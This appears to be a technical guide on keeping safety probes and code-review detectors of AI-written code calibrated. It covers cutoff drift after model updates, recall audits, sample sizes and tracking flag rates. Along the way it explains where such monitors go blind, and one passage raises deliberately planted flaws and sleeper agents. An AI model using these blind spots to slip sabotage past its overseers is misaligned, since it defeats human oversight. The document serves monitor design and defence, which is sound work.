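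A detector's cutoff can fail after the model changes, even if AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the cutoffs of probes for harmful prompts so that they flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later release or training stage. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and recall rose from 40% to 79%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. In another test, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value and recall fell from 74% to 37%.

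Suppose a code probe checks 1,000 changes, 50 of them defective, and shifts as in the worst case. Before the update, it would flag about 20 defective changes and 10 sound ones. Afterwards, it would flag about 40 defective changes and 144 sound ones, and precision would fall from 67% to 22%.

To repair the detector after a model update, the team runs a saved set of sound changes through the updated model and moves the cutoff until it flags the intended share of them. This brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine tests where Shire and Kim reported that rate. For a target of 0.35%, a set of 1,000 sound changes is too small because only three or four would score above the cutoff, compared with about 17 in a set of 5,000.

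Resetting the cutoff does not restore lost recall, so the team also needs a stored set of defective changes. If the probe's ranking has become worse, the team can retrain the probe or try Duan's repair, which maps the new hidden states back to the old ones and needs no labels. That repair fixed the AUROC in all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried a similar repair with one way of fitting the map, the false positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. The team therefore needs to reset the cutoff even after a successful repair.

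None of these experiments used code probes, so the size of the shifts may differ for code. The advice to retest applies anyway, and what to retest depends on the change:

| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The model whose hidden states the probe reads, or the prompt around the code | The cutoff on stored sound code, then recall on stored defective code |
| The model that writes the code, when a separate reviewer reads it | Precision and recall on new code from the updated writer |
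| The programming language, libraries or type of task | Everything, on newly labelled code of that kind |

A team that runs its own reviewer model can avoid most changes in the reviewer by keeping the same version. But a new writer model will still make different mistakes, and the team can't detect that change by testing the detector on stored examples from the old writer.

### Counting the defects that the probe misses

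Checking flags measures precision but says nothing about missed defects. To estimate recall, the team also has to audit a random sample of unflagged code. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the calculation for document searches, and it works for code too. If the probe flags D defective items and leaves N items unflagged, and an audit of n unflagged items finds r defects, then

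estimated missed defects = N × r / n

estimated recall = D / (D + N × r / n)

Suppose a probe with 60% recall and a 10% false positive rate checks 100,000 changes, of which 5,000 are defective. It flags 12,500 changes, and 3,000 of those are defective. Of the 87,500 it doesn't flag, 2,000 (2.3%) are defective. If the team audits 400 unflagged changes and finds nine defective ones, it would estimate that the probe missed 1,969 and has a recall of 60%. Because the audit found only nine, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 77%.

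A very small audit can be worse than none because it can falsely suggest perfect recall. An audit of 100 changes has a 10% chance of finding no defects. Even then, by the rule of 3/n, up to 3% of unflagged changes could be defective, and recall could be as low as 53%.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, work out the sample size for a similar problem, estimating how many harmful posts a filter misses. If p is the share of unflagged items that are defective and e is the acceptable relative error in p, then for 95% confidence

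n = (1.96 / e)² × (1 − p) / p

The table applies this to the same probe at different base rates, assuming that the team has checked every flag and that the true recall is 60%.

| Base rate | Defective share of unflagged changes | Audits to place recall between 50% and 75% (e = 0.5) | Audits to place recall between 56% and 65% (e = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% | about 660 | about 4,100 |
| 2.2% | 1% | about 1,500 | about 9,500 |
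| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 15,000 | about 96,000 |

The number of missed defects the audit finds matters most. The team needs to find about 15 for the rough estimate and about 95 for the finer one, however many changes it has to read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about scanners that search AI transcripts for rare violations.

A team can reduce labelling by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Wei and colleagues sorted unflagged comments into eight groups by a classifier's score, labelled 50 from each, and then labelled more from the groups where the labels varied most. They weighted each group by its size to keep the estimate unbiased. They needed about 940 labels instead of 2,247.

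Grouping changes by the probe's own score would save less, because the audit is meant to find defects that the probe has already scored too low. In the example with a 5% base rate and normally distributed scores, sampling the highest-scoring fifth of unflagged changes more heavily reduces the audit from about 4,100 changes to 3,500. A separate reviewer model's score would probably work better. The team should still sample the lowest-scoring group, because it contains the probe's worst errors.

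If the auditor misses defects in unflagged changes, the audit can overstate the probe's recall. Claude Opus 5 could review 4,100 changes for about $12,000, at the price Yang and colleagues measured, but it missed 28% of the bugs in their benchmark. If it found only 72% of the defects the probe missed, while people confirmed every defect among the flagged changes, the probe's recall would appear to be 68% instead of 60%. Having the same auditor judge a mix of flagged and unflagged changes, without knowing which are which, would reduce this bias.

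If deliberate flaws are as rare as one hopes, random audits will find too few of them to measure the probe's recall. The team can instead have a test model write flaws on purpose, mix them with ordinary changes in a closed test environment, and count how many the probe catches. This measures recall only for flaws like the planted ones, a limitation Anthropic's researchers also saw in their sleeper agents.

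### Watching the base rate and the flags that people act on

Between audits, the share of changes that the probe flags is the cheapest warning sign. It depends on both the base rate b and the false positive rate:

share flagged = recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)

In the example, the probe flags 12.5% of changes. Suppose this rises to 15%. If the writer is making more mistakes, the base rate has doubled to 10% and precision has risen from 24% to 40%. If the cutoff has drifted, the false positive rate is now about 12.6% and precision has fallen to 20%. Checking about 100 flags should be enough to tell the two cases apart.

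The team should also track the share of flags that developers act on, and regularly check some of the flags they dismiss. If precision is steady but developers act on fewer flags, they may not understand the flags or may have stopped trusting them, and retraining the probe will not help. If precision falls too, either the probe has become worse or defects have become rarer.

If a better coding model reduces the base rate of defects from 5% to 2%, the same probe's precision falls from 24% to 11%. The team then needs a better detector or a stricter cutoff, which will catch fewer of the remaining defects.
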